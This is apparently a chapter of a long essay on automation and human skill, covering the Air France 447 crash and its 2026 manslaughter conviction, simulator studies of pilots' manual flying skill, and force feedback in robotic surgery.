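At 02:10:51 the stall warning began again and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back on the stick again. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. About 15 seconds into the warning, all the speed displays agreed again and were correct. The fault that began the emergency had lasted about a minute, and the aircraft hit the sea more than three minutes after it ended.

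The monitoring pilot took control at 02:11:37, but the flying pilot took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain returned five seconds later. By then the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up and its engines near full power. It was dropping so steeply that the air met the wings at more than 40°, far beyond the angle at which they stall. The copilots told the captain that they had lost control and tried everything.

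The captain did not identify the stall either. The flying pilot reduced the thrust to idle and later pushed the nose down for a time, but the angle of attack never fell below 35° whenever the sensors could measure it. Near the end, both copilots moved their sticks at the same time. The last recorded values showed the nose 16° above the horizon and a descent of almost 11,000 feet a minute.

### What the crew noticed and what they could still do

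The crew noticed some things quickly and never noticed others, so a single figure for their chance of noticing an error (*d* in the earlier formula) would hide how much that chance varied.

| Problem | When someone noticed | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot off | At once | The flying pilot took the controls |
| Speed readings lost | After about 11 seconds | Neither pilot called for the procedure |
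| Unwanted climb | After about 22 seconds | The flying pilot lowered the nose too little |
| Stall | Never, as far as the recording shows | The flying pilot mostly kept the nose up |

On Qantas Flight 72, the captain noticed the dive immediately but could not stop it because the aircraft did not respond to his stick. On Flight 447, the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout, and the engines worked normally. For at least the first 45 seconds, the crew could have prevented the crash with modest stick movements. They therefore failed to deal with the stall mainly because they did not detect it.

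The climb is different, because the monitoring pilot did detect it. His instructions gave no altitude or nose angle to aim for, and he could not easily see how his colleague was moving the sidestick on the far side of the cockpit. He then went back to working out the fault, probably because the nose had come down and he thought the correction was under way. In the formula, one person both notices and stops an error. In a crew, one pilot may notice the error while the other is flying, and the chance of stopping it (*i*) then depends on how well they talk to each other.

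BEA also simulated the flight with the flying pilot leaving the stick alone, and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually further left with very little change in pitch or altitude. After taking over, he therefore had to keep the wings level but needed to make almost no pitch inputs, and the pitch inputs he did make caused the damage.

Why he pulled back is less certain. The investigators thought surprise explained the first movement fairly well. The iced probes had also made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, which he may have tried to correct, and he had wanted to climb for some time. The investigators found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. The possibilities they listed include that he was absorbed in levelling the wings, or that he had no attention left for the aircraft's path while he tried to understand the fault.

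### The stall warning and the displays

The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, which the cockpit did not display. If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. The designers chose this because the sensors need enough airflow to read reliably, and a warning based on bad readings could be false.

But Flight 447 was so deeply stalled that its speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped at about the moment the captain walked in, although the danger had grown. When the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back. It restarted ten times before the crash. On at least two of those occasions he pulled back, and the warning stopped again. A pilot relying on the warning would have concluded that pulling back was right and pushing the nose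 down was wrong.

The first two warnings were also misleading, but less so. The angle that triggers the alarm depends on the aircraft's speed. With all three probes blocked, the computers set this angle too high and cut short a warning that should have lasted several seconds. The monitoring pilot asked what the warning was, and the crew never mentioned it again.

By the time of the long stall warning, an altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds since the autopilot disconnected. BEA cites experiments in which people under a heavy workload miss alarms, particularly when what they hear conflicts with what they see. It is therefore possible that neither copilot registered the stall warning, even though it is plainly audible on the recording.

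One of several misleading cues in the cockpit was the flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot where to steer. It disappeared when the airspeed readings became inconsistent and came back when two of them agreed. It returned in a mode that holds a rate of climb, with a target of 6,000 feet a minute at first and 1,400 later. Pilots normally specify the goal, but here the crossbars were guiding the pilot toward targets that nobody had chosen and that came from his own accidental climb. Investigators thought he probably followed the crossbars, but they could not be sure.

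The fault screen listed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The flying pilot said he had the impression of speed, and he reduced the thrust and tried to extend the speed brakes. The shaking from the stall would have fitted that belief, because some of his training material linked shaking to excessive speed as well as to stalls, although on an A330 it occurs only near a stall.

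Automatic trim also removed the increasing pull on the stick that warns pilots of older aircraft that they are losing speed, so an A330 in alternate law can slow down and stall without that pull. As the flying pilot held the nose up, the system moved the horizontal tail from 3° to 13° nose-up over about a minute, and it stayed there until the end of the flight.

### Training for a different failure

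All three pilots had practised responding to a loss of speed readings in a simulator during the previous training season. But the exercise was set at low altitude and did not include the many messages that appeared on the screen on Flight 447. The pilots also knew in advance that the readings would fail, so they could learn the steps of the procedure but had no practice in recognising when to use it.

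The wording of the procedure made this harder. Airbus wanted crews to set a standard nose angle and thrust from memory if the false readings endangered the flight, then look up more exact values. Air France split this into an emergency manoeuvre and a less urgent checklist, and its crews tended to associate the manoeuvre with avoiding high ground. A pilot cruising at 35,000 feet could reasonably think it did not apply.

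Stall training had a similar gap. The copilots had encountered stalls in basic training and in one or two A320 simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet. At that height, an aircraft has a fairly wide margin before the stall warning sounds. In cruise at 35,000 feet, the margin on an A330 is about 1.5° of angle of attack, and the engines have little spare thrust, so a pilot has to lower the nose and give up altitude to recover.

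In a conclusion close to Bainbridge's, the BEA found that the safety case assumed a surprised crew would first control the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, and that it made no provision for a crew losing both abilities together. Designers had treated control and diagnosis as two defences. On Flight 447, losing control of the flight path made the fault harder to diagnose, and without a diagnosis it was harder to regain control.

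### The crews who kept control

BEA studied 13 earlier cases on A330s and A340s, from five airlines, in which the speed readings failed during cruise, as they did on Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected every time, and in 12 cases the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The stall warning sounded in nine. In one case the readings were wrong for three minutes and 20 seconds, over three times as long as on Flight 447. No aircraft left its safe range of speeds and angles. Apart from deliberate descents, they all stayed within about 1,000 feet of their cruising altitude.

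Those results look bad for the Flight 447 crew. The other pilots held a normal cruise attitude or descended to gain a margin, and the failure passed, so it is hard to argue that ice in the probes made the crash inevitable.

However, the same study found no sign that any of the 13 crews had carried out the procedure for unreliable speed, even the steps they were supposed to know by heart. Four crews did not identify the problem. In a related set of 17 crew accounts, many pilots said the stall warning surprised them and they tended not to believe it. These crews survived because they made gentle inputs, but the defence that Airbus, Air France and the regulators relied on had failed each time.

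A case outside the 13 came closer to disaster. In 2003 both pilots of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled back on their sticks when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. They then pushed hard forward in response to the stall warnings, and over four minutes the people on board went from almost twice their normal weight to slightly less than weightless. The aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude. The Air France crew were therefore not the only pilots to make sudden, excessive inputs, although the TAM pilots probably saved their flight by pushing forward when warned of a stall.

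Thirteen safe outcomes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If one in five such events led to a crash, 13 in a row would still end safely about 5% of the time. The real risk must have been much lower, because airlines knew of other events that the investigators could not study. But so few safe outcomes could not show that the procedure was working, and the authorities had treated the procedure as one reason the risk was acceptable.

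EASA reviewed the known events with Airbus in March 2009. It kept the failure rated "major", below "hazardous", and did not require airlines to change their probes. Air France was replacing its probes with a newer model anyway and modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off. After the crash, EASA's test pilots tried the failure in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the rating. They presumably knew what they were testing, so the result is a poor guide to how a crew taken by surprise at night would respond. The tests of Boeing's assumptions about the 737 MAX had a similar weakness.

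### From dismissal to conviction

The pilots died in the crash, so the criminal case concerned only Airbus and Air France. Both companies were charged with involuntary manslaughter, which in French law covers deaths caused by carelessness or negligence. They were under investigation or on trial for most of the next 17 years, and the result changed more than once.

On 29 August 2019 the investigating judges dismissed the case. They thought the evidence was insufficient, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. The families appealed, and on 12 May 2021 a chamber of the Paris Court of Appeal ordered a trial. The prosecutors told the trial court that a conviction was "impossible".

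On 17 April 2023 the court found that both companies had been imprudent in some respects but acquitted them because there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, in the words quoted by Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

The general prosecutor's office appealed ten days later. The Paris Court of Appeal heard the case between September and November 2025 and convicted both companies on 21 May 2026. It fined each company €225,000, the legal maximum, and ordered them to pay all the costs of the proceedings (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The court called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

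### The six faults

The Paris Court of Appeal's summary of the faults it found, *Les fautes retenues*, lists four by Airbus and two by Air France.

| Company | Fault | Why it mattered, according to the court |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Fault display | A general message giving the origin of the failure in the first seconds would have let the crew react properly |
| Airbus | No stall-recovery procedure before the crash | The procedure would have let the crew react properly while the aircraft was still recoverable |
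| Airbus | Severity underrated | A "hazardous" rating would have let EASA order changes to procedures and training, and ground the aircraft |
| Airbus | Failure to inform airlines | Silence and delay held back decisions about training |
| Air France | Inadequate training | Crews had no suitable preparation for this situation |
| Air France | Poor use of crews' incident reports | Pilots did not get the information they needed from events in 2008 and 2009 |

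Inadequate training is the fault that the investigation supports most strongly. BEA listed the lack of high-altitude practice among the factors that explained the accident. Air France could have provided this practice earlier, since it added a simulator session in the summer of 2009 that included high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall. But the training before the crash met the regulations of the time, and no simulator exercise can fully reproduce surprise.

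The fault display is harder to judge. The flight computers had a check designed to detect several blocked probes at once, and it worked. But the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, so the crew had to work out the cause themselves. That seems a clear design failure, but both pilots had said within seconds that something was wrong with their speeds, so a message about speed would have repeated what they knew. Its main value would have been to show them that this one fault explained all the others, which they probably never understood.

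A crew has to recognise a stall to apply a stall-recovery procedure, and this crew did not. Even so, a procedure that began with lowering the nose might have helped. The flying pilot used full thrust and raised the nose to roughly 12°, which is close to what pilots were then taught to do about a stall warning just after take-off. If he was half-remembering that rule, the procedure could have given him a better one. The investigators mention this only as a possibility.

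The court's experts believed the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, about where it was when the captain returned. The investigators thought it was "doubtless already too late" by then, although they said an exceptionally purposeful crew might perhaps have recovered it. If the experts are right, a better procedure would have had more time to work and could have helped the captain as well as the copilots.

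The court held that Airbus's severity rating had deprived EASA of the chance to act. But EASA had reviewed the events and reached the same rating, which it repeated after the crash. The court's view makes most sense if EASA relied on Airbus to understand the danger, as it partly did, since the March 2009 review was joint. Even so, a franker assessment from Airbus might not have changed EASA's mind.

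Airbus gave airlines about ten presentations on unreliable speed readings between 1998 and 2008, and the last one covered surprise and the risk of a high-altitude stall. The court faulted the company specifically for delaying an urgent warning to airlines about ice crystals when it had the means to send one. The investigation partly supports this criticism. According to the investigators, the industry exchanged plenty of technical information and used it to improve the probes, but nobody dealt with the fact that crews were not following the procedure.

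Incident reports should have revealed that. Air France crews had reported speed failures, and the airline sent its pilots a note about them, a response the court judged ineffective. BEA observed that such reports often didn't show how serious an event had been. This partly excuses the airline, but it is also a reason to check the recorded flight data instead of relying on what crews wrote.

### Whether the pilots' errors broke the causal chain

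Airbus argued that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident. If a person freely does something unexpected and harmful, a court may find that the act broke the chain of causation between an earlier fault and the harm. For example, a garage that fits poor brakes may escape blame if the driver crashes on purpose.

The Cour d'appel de Paris rejected this argument outright, saying that the faults it had found ruled it out and that the case file contradicted it. In explaining nearly every fault, the court said the crew had lacked a message, a procedure, training or a warning that would have enabled them to "react as they should". On this view, the companies' negligence did its harm through the pilots' errors, which makes those errors a weak defence for the companies.

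This argument is persuasive for errors that the companies could foresee. They knew that crews had been surprised and had not applied the procedure, and a reasonable airline would expect some pilots to react worse than others. The argument is less persuasive for the flying pilot's long pull on the stick, which even the investigators struggled to explain. The TAM flight makes that pull somewhat more foreseeable, since it showed six years earlier that pilots might pull back violently. However, those pilots did not keep pulling back through a stall warning.

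The courts also appear to have asked different questions about causation. The trial court, which acquitted the companies, looked for an indisputable link between their mistakes and the crash. The appeal court found that each fault had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. It can be certain that a fault contributed to a dangerous situation without being certain that correcting it would have saved the aircraft. The word "indirect" matters because, since 2000, French law has required an especially serious fault to convict an individual who caused a death indirectly, but only ordinary negligence to convict a company.

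Some invented numbers show how far apart the two approaches can be. Suppose that correcting any one of the six faults would have had a 30% chance of saving the flight. Then no single fault was more likely than not to have made the difference. But if the six chances were independent, the chance that at least one correction would have worked is

$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 88\%$$

Two people who agree on all the facts could reach different verdicts, one acquitting after examining each fault separately and the other convicting after considering the faults together. On these assumptions, the true figure would be lower because the corrections overlap. For instance, better information for airlines would have helped mainly by improving training.

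Both companies announced that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews questions of law without rehearing the evidence. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own submissions. According to Claims Journal, Air France pointed out that earlier decisions had twice ruled out its criminal liability, and acknowledged that its appeal would prolong the process for the families. These points suggest that the legal question is close, but they do not rebut the appeal court's reasoning. No decision by the Court of Cassation was public in early December 2026, so the conviction is not final.

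### Elish's reading after the ruling

In her 2019 paper, Madeleine Elish used Flight 447 as one of her main examples of a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. She argued that attention had focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they suddenly faced.

The legal history up to 2023 fits her account quite well. The companies' defence blamed the three dead pilots. The court found no certain link to anyone else and acquitted the companies, which left the pilots' errors as the most visible explanation. The French pilots' union SNPL had joined the case as a civil party to resist that outcome. SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) welcomes the conviction as confirmation that the crash was not an isolated human error. The union has an interest in saying so, but the investigators' findings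 on training and displays also support that view.

The 2026 ruling goes against Elish's prediction, since a court examined the nearest human operators and placed criminal responsibility entirely with the manufacturer and the airline. Her idea therefore works better as a description of the pressure to blame operators than as a rule about where blame ends up. Institutions with enough time and evidence can resist that pressure. In this case, doing so took a deep-sea search, a pilots' union, families willing to challenge a dismissal, and almost 17 years.

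Her definition also needs some adjustment to fit the case. The pilots had a great deal of physical control, because the aircraft did what they asked until it was deep in the stall, but they lacked knowledge. This means the first of the two usual conditions for blame, knowledge, was mostly unmet, and most of the faults the court listed were missed opportunities for the companies to supply it.

The fines were small for the companies, together coming to less than €2,000 for each person who died. Daily Sabah calls the penalties symbolic and expects the damage to reputation to matter more. The case covered only the two companies, not their regulators. EASA had accepted the same severity rating as Airbus, and BEA judged that the French authority overseeing Air France had lacked adequate means to detect the weaknesses in the airline's crews. That authority carried out about 80 inspections a year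 on an airline making 350,000 flights.

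## What automated cockpits do to pilots' flying skill

According to their records, both copilots on Flight 447 had kept in practice, but the Paris court still faulted Air France's training. Rules on recent practice mostly count take-offs and landings, so an airline pilot can satisfy them while the autopilot flies nearly everything in between. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that automation is in use for about 90% of flying time. Several research teams have therefore used simulators to measure how well working airline pilots fly with the automation switched off.

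### Two ways to fly a descent

Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014) gives an example of a calculation that the automation takes over. An airliner is cruising at 39,000 feet, and air traffic control wants it to cross a certain point at 16,000 feet. Losing 23,000 feet takes 11.5 minutes at 2,000 feet a minute. At 5.5 nautical miles a minute, the airliner has to start down about 63 nautical miles before the point.

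A pilot flying without automation does this sum roughly in their head, lowers the nose at the right moment and adjusts the thrust. For the rest of the descent, the pilot scans the instruments and corrects any drift by hand. The pilot must also keep track of where the aircraft is and what comes after the crossing point.

With the flight management computer, the pilot enters the route, heights and speeds in advance. The computer then calculates when to descend, starts the descent and steers. As a middle option between this and flying by hand, the pilot can decide when to start down, dial 16,000 feet into a panel and press a button. The pilot specifies goals in both cases, but a pilot who uses the panel still plans the descent.

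Pilots can also fly by hand while following the flight director's crossbars, but then they practise only the control movements, not the scanning and judgement that would otherwise guide them.

### Hand-eye skill and mental skill

Flying by hand exercises hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) and mental skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising that an instrument has failed. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The hand-eye skills people had learned thoroughly had lasted surprisingly well, but the mental skills had faded significantly.

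Airline pilots may stop doing some of the work of flying even though they never go four months without flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same split in 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (the climb away from an abandoned landing) in a NASA simulator, with and without the automation. A second pilot did as asked but never volunteered help. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none practised navigating without the computer.

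The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. With everything off, they strayed from their assigned course once in 48 opportunities during the arrival. On the missed approach, they controlled speed better with everything off, missing two of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 12 of 32 when they flew by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust on.

Navigation was much worse. When the researchers took away the flight management computer, only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all of them still knew how to tune the radio beacons, but they no longer checked the chart, worked out where they were or planned what had to happen next.

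The researchers also created three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify them. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what it was or avoided the consequences. When one altimeter began to lag, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it more than 300 feet away from their assigned altitude. These included all five who did not compare it with the other altimeters and seven of the 11 who did.

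In the third fault, every airspeed reading was wrong, as at the start of the Flight 447 emergency. All but one pilot followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. The chance of noticing an error, *d* in the earlier formula, can therefore be close to 1 for sensing that something is odd but much lower for knowing which instrument to distrust, which a takeover usually requires.

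Pilots who said their airline's training sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better on these faults. The researchers suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and does not help pilots with others.

The 16 pilots' mental skills were weak in this experiment, but nobody had tested them earlier in their careers, so it is unclear how much those skills had declined. Some decline is the most likely explanation, because all of them had trained to navigate by beacon and most had trained to deal with puzzling instrument readings.

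### Practice in the past month

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) looked for what distinguishes pilots who fly well by hand. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline on an approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind and no autopilot, flight director or automatic thrust. Cloud then forced each pilot to abandon the landing. An examiner judged that 78% flew to the standard the airline wanted and the other 22% were tolerable but not an example to others.

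The number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the past month predicted their performance, but their total flying hours did not predict any aspect of it. The clearest link was with airspeed, which pilots with more recent practice held steadier (the correlation between practice and airspeed variation was −0.44). This accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steadily they held airspeed. On average, they had made 25 flights that month and flown three approaches by hand.

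Ebbatson tested more than 70 measures, so about four would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. Recent practice was significantly related to 12 measures. Career hours in older, less automated aircraft were significantly related to six, none of which concerned how accurately the aircraft followed its path. This is decent evidence that recent practice matters, but weak evidence that early experience protects a pilot for life.

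These results may understate the problem. Every pilot had just passed an annual licence check in the same simulator, so they were warmed up and the sample excluded the weakest pilots. However, pilots who fly well may choose to fly by hand more often, in which case their skill would be causing the practice.

A comparison of long-haul and short-haul crews partly avoids that difficulty, because the type of flying largely determines how many landings a pilot gets. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann report on 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random. They flew an approach to Munich by hand, in gusty wind and low cloud, without a flight director. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give these averages for the four groups:

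| Group | Age | Total flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

The short-haul pilots followed the approach path more accurately, and the type of fleet predicted performance better than any other factor. Age and years since flight school cannot easily explain the difference, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school longer ago.

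The gap is clearest between the groups at the extremes. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, which was apparently part of the same project. The captains' typical deviation was more than twice as large as the first officers'. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits for a licence test. With groups this small, a difference in failures that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the average deviations are the stronger evidence.

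The long-haul pilots flew an A340, which is over four times heavier than the short-haul pilots' A320. Airbus designed its fly-by-wire aircraft to handle alike, and the licence limits are the same for both, but the researchers accept that the aircraft may explain some of the difference.

### Where the studies agree

Casner's team found hand-eye skill mostly intact and Haslbeck's found it eroded, but they measured it differently. Casner's team counted a course error on an approach only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged small deviations over the whole approach. A long-haul pilot rusty enough to do badly on Haslbeck and Hoermann's measure could easily still count as safe on Casner's. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found that the basic instrument flying of a small group of US airline pilots fell below the standard for their licence.

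Ebbatson and the Haslbeck team also agree that a long career does little to protect flying skill without recent practice. This supports Bainbridge's prediction that skill decays, although, judging by Casner's work, the mental side of flying may suffer more than the fine movements Bainbridge emphasised.

None of these researchers followed the same pilots for years, so none measured decay directly. Pilots in the simulators also knew that someone was watching and that something would probably go wrong, and nobody was in danger. Ebbatson expects pilots to do better in a simulator than in a real emergency. Flying two metres off the ideal path endangers no one, and the experiments cannot show how many more accidents a given increase in deviation would cause.

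### Whether pilots pay attention

Pilots can help preserve their mental skills by following along while the computer flies, checking its calculations and its course against the chart. In *Thoughts in Flight*, researchers asked 18 pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about during a simulated arrival into New York. The pilots chose how much automation to use. At the higher level, 56% of their thoughts were about planning and other wider aspects of the flight, compared with 29% at the lower level. Automation appears to have freed them to think beyond the immediate task of flying, as its designers promised.

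At both levels, around a fifth of the pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with the flight. That share depended more on whether the pilots had anything to do. It was 2% when a pilot was operating the automation and 25% when nobody was touching it.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills*, the pilots whose minds wandered more also made more errors when navigating without the computer (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that daydreaming while the computer navigates lets the skill fade. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. People who daydream may also make more mistakes at everything.

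Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, studied the second pilot, whose job is to monitor. They used the same 16 pilots, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Airlines require the monitoring pilot to call out when the aircraft nears an assigned altitude. This rule followed a 1972 crash in Florida, in which the crew was preoccupied with a faulty light bulb and did not notice that the plane was descending. The pilots in the study missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%.

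The pilots did not get worse at making callouts over time, unlike the people in the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited, although each session lasted only about 16 minutes. Interruptions caused many of the misses. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring but 42% when they were talking or operating equipment. Wandering thoughts also preceded or followed many of the misses, particularly on the arrival, where one callout came straight after another. On the approach, which had more gaps between callouts, pilots mostly daydreamed when no callout was due.

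The monitoring pilots' minds wandered about as often when their colleague was flying by hand as when the automation was flying. A pilot's role mattered more. With the automation flying, pilots in charge of the controls reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time and monitoring pilots 41%, although both were watching the same reliable machine and had similar amounts to do. Feeling responsible for the flight seems to keep a person's attention on it better than being told to watch it does.

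A monitoring pilot who misses a quarter of the callouts still makes the other three quarters, and those would be lost if that pilot were removed. In 2025 EASA published a study of flights in which one pilot would sit alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately demonstrate that these flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty.

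### More practice, and where to get it

In the United States, a working group of regulators and industry reviewed how crews use automated flight systems. The advisory committee PARC delivered the review to the FAA, with 29 findings and 18 recommendations (PARC, 2013). According to a summary of the group's report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, the first recommendation concerns manual flying, and one of the report's main themes is the decline of pilots' knowledge and skills. The group also found that more and more airlines had written policies on automation, but that the policies needed work, according to ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-10*.

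Detailed guidance took another nine years. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) covers manual flying, monitoring and the use of automation. AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* reports that the draft guidance told airlines to give pilots suitable chances to fly by hand. bLizZuE's pilot-forum post *AC 120-123* quotes passages encouraging pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and to practise with different combinations of automation switched off.

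Which skills pilots practice depends on which automated systems they turn off. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, and his team thinks this probably does too little to maintain instrument scanning skills. It does nothing to maintain navigation skills if the computer still draws the route on a map.

Practising on passenger flights also carries a risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand in good weather. They had not set the flight director correctly, so it did not prompt them to descend and the aircraft was slightly high. They switched the flight director off and continued. The pilot let the speed fall too far, landed heavily and struck the tail on the runway, causing substantial damage. Some pilots told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22", because flying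 by hand might take them outside the airline's limits but not doing so would let their skill decay.

The accident supports both sides. The passengers would have been safer with the autopilot on, but the investigators also found the pilot's manual skill inadequate, and such a pilot will eventually have to land without the autopilot. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommends that each airline formally assess the risks of practising manual flying on passenger flights before it sets a policy. A sensible policy would probably favour practice in quiet airspace and good weather, when the other pilot has time to monitor.

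Simulators avoid the danger to passengers, but pilots don't spend much time in them. The pilots Haslbeck and Kirchner tested had four simulator events a year. If skill depends on practice in the past month, as Ebbatson's results suggest, one session every three months may not be enough. *Flying the Needles* proposes that long-haul pilots also fly short-haul routes or switch between the two more often, which would give them more landings without adding unusual risk. For the mental skills, Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that ordinary computer-based simulators, which are far cheaper than full-motion ones, can help.

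Upset-recovery training teaches pilots to recover an aircraft that has left its normal range of attitudes or speeds. US airlines have had to provide it since 2019, along with practice flying by hand in stalls and after losing airspeed readings. The training appears to work better when the failures are varied and unpredictable. In a 2018 simulator experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, pilots who had trained on such failures coped better with a later surprise than pilots who, like the Flight 447 crew, had trained on predictable ones.

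Attention may be easier to restore than skill. *Thoughts in Flight* cites an earlier experiment by Casner in which pilots using an electronic map lost track of where they were. Even a perfunctory conversation about their position and next destination reversed the effect, although a crew that repeats this conversation on every flight may come to recite it without thinking.

### Who has to keep the skill alive

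Pilots have some responsibility for maintaining their manual flying skill, because they often decide when to switch the autopilot off. Ebbatson thinks their attitude to risk partly explains why some practise much more than others. But long-haul pilots cannot schedule extra landings for themselves or book a simulator. ICAO (2024), the United Nations aviation agency, describes many pilots as reluctant or unable to practise manual flight. Reluctant pilots can be persuaded to practise, but those whose airlines forbid hand-flying have no legitimate way to do so on the job.

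Airlines control rosters, simulator sessions and automation policy, so they have the most power to preserve pilots' flying skill. But they also pay for the training and save money by providing less of it, which is a reason for regulators to set a minimum. A required number of landings is a poor minimum because it doesn't test whether a pilot can navigate without the computer or diagnose a failed instrument.

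The FAA's 2022 document contains recommended practices, which airlines can decline to follow. In a safety alert that year, the agency also asked, but did not require, airlines to build manual flying into their policies, training and proficiency checks (FAA, 2022). As late as 2016, it had no process for ensuring that airlines' pilots learned to monitor automation and stayed proficient at flying by hand. Training in stalls and upsets is mandatory, but it covers rare emergencies more than the everyday work of knowing where the aircraft is.

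## Teleoperated surgery: working through a console and learning to use it

Surgeons who operate through a console stay in practice because their own hands still control every cut and stitch, whereas airline pilots get out of practice when the autopilot does the flying. But the machine removes most of the surgeon's sense of touch. It also lets one surgeon do work that used to need two people, and as a result many trainees have lost opportunities to practise.

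### From the hand to the instrument

The best-known system is the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. Surgeons use it for a form of laparoscopy, or keyhole surgery, in which they work through small cuts with long, thin instruments and a camera. In an abdominal operation, the team inflates the abdomen with gas to make room, places narrow tubes called ports through its wall, and attaches the robot's four arms. The surgeon then leaves the sterile area, sits at a console about 15 feet away, and looks into a viewer showing a magnified three-dimensional picture.

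The surgeon's fingers move two hand controllers, and a computer drives the instruments to match. Intuitive Surgical says the system scales, filters and translates the surgeon's movements. At 3:1 scaling, a three-centimetre movement at the console becomes one centimetre inside the patient. The filter can separate tremor from deliberate movement because a hand trembles about ten times a second, much faster than it moves on purpose.

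In ordinary laparoscopy, a hand-held instrument pivots where it enters the body, so its tip goes left when the surgeon's hand goes right. Translation also corrects this reversal, and the da Vinci's instrument tips move the same way as the hand. A small wrist near the tip lets the instrument bend, which makes stitching easier. Pedals let the surgeon switch between arms or briefly disconnect the controllers to bring both hands back to a comfortable position. The instruments stop if the surgeon's head leaves the viewer.

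Patients benefit most clearly from the small cuts, which ordinary laparoscopy also offers. John Yaxley and colleagues randomly assigned 326 men in Brisbane to robotic or open removal of the prostate. They reported in 2016 that the robotic group lost much less blood, but that urinary and sexual function were similar in both groups three months after surgery. One surgeon did the robotic operations and another the open ones, so the trial compared two surgeons as well as two methods.

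### Operating without touch

In open surgery, a surgeon can feel a hard lump, an artery pulsing under fat, or a thread tightening before it snaps. A hand-held laparoscopic instrument still passes some force along its shaft to the surgeon's hand. The da Vinci surgical robot has no mechanical connection between the surgeon's hands and the instruments, so until recently it passed on almost no force.

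Surgeons learn to judge force by eye rather than by touch. Tissue stretches and turns pale under pressure, and a thread straightens as it tightens. Surgeons can see these signs only within the camera's view, so an instrument outside it can press on an organ without their noticing.

In 2023 Max Bergholz and colleagues pooled 56 papers that compared robotic systems with and without artificial touch. People with artificial touch used less force, finished sooner and worked more accurately. The benefits were generally smaller for more experienced surgeons, which fits the idea that experts have largely learned to replace touch with sight.

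The da Vinci 5, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2024, can use instruments with force sensors. When one of these instruments pushes or pulls on tissue, the hand controllers push back against the surgeon's fingers. Michael Awad, a surgeon at Washington University in St. Louis, and colleagues tested the system that year on bench models. Surgeons held tissue aside, separated it and stitched it, with the feedback on and off. With the feedback at its most sensitive setting, the largest forces were about a third to a half lower than with it off, depending on the task.

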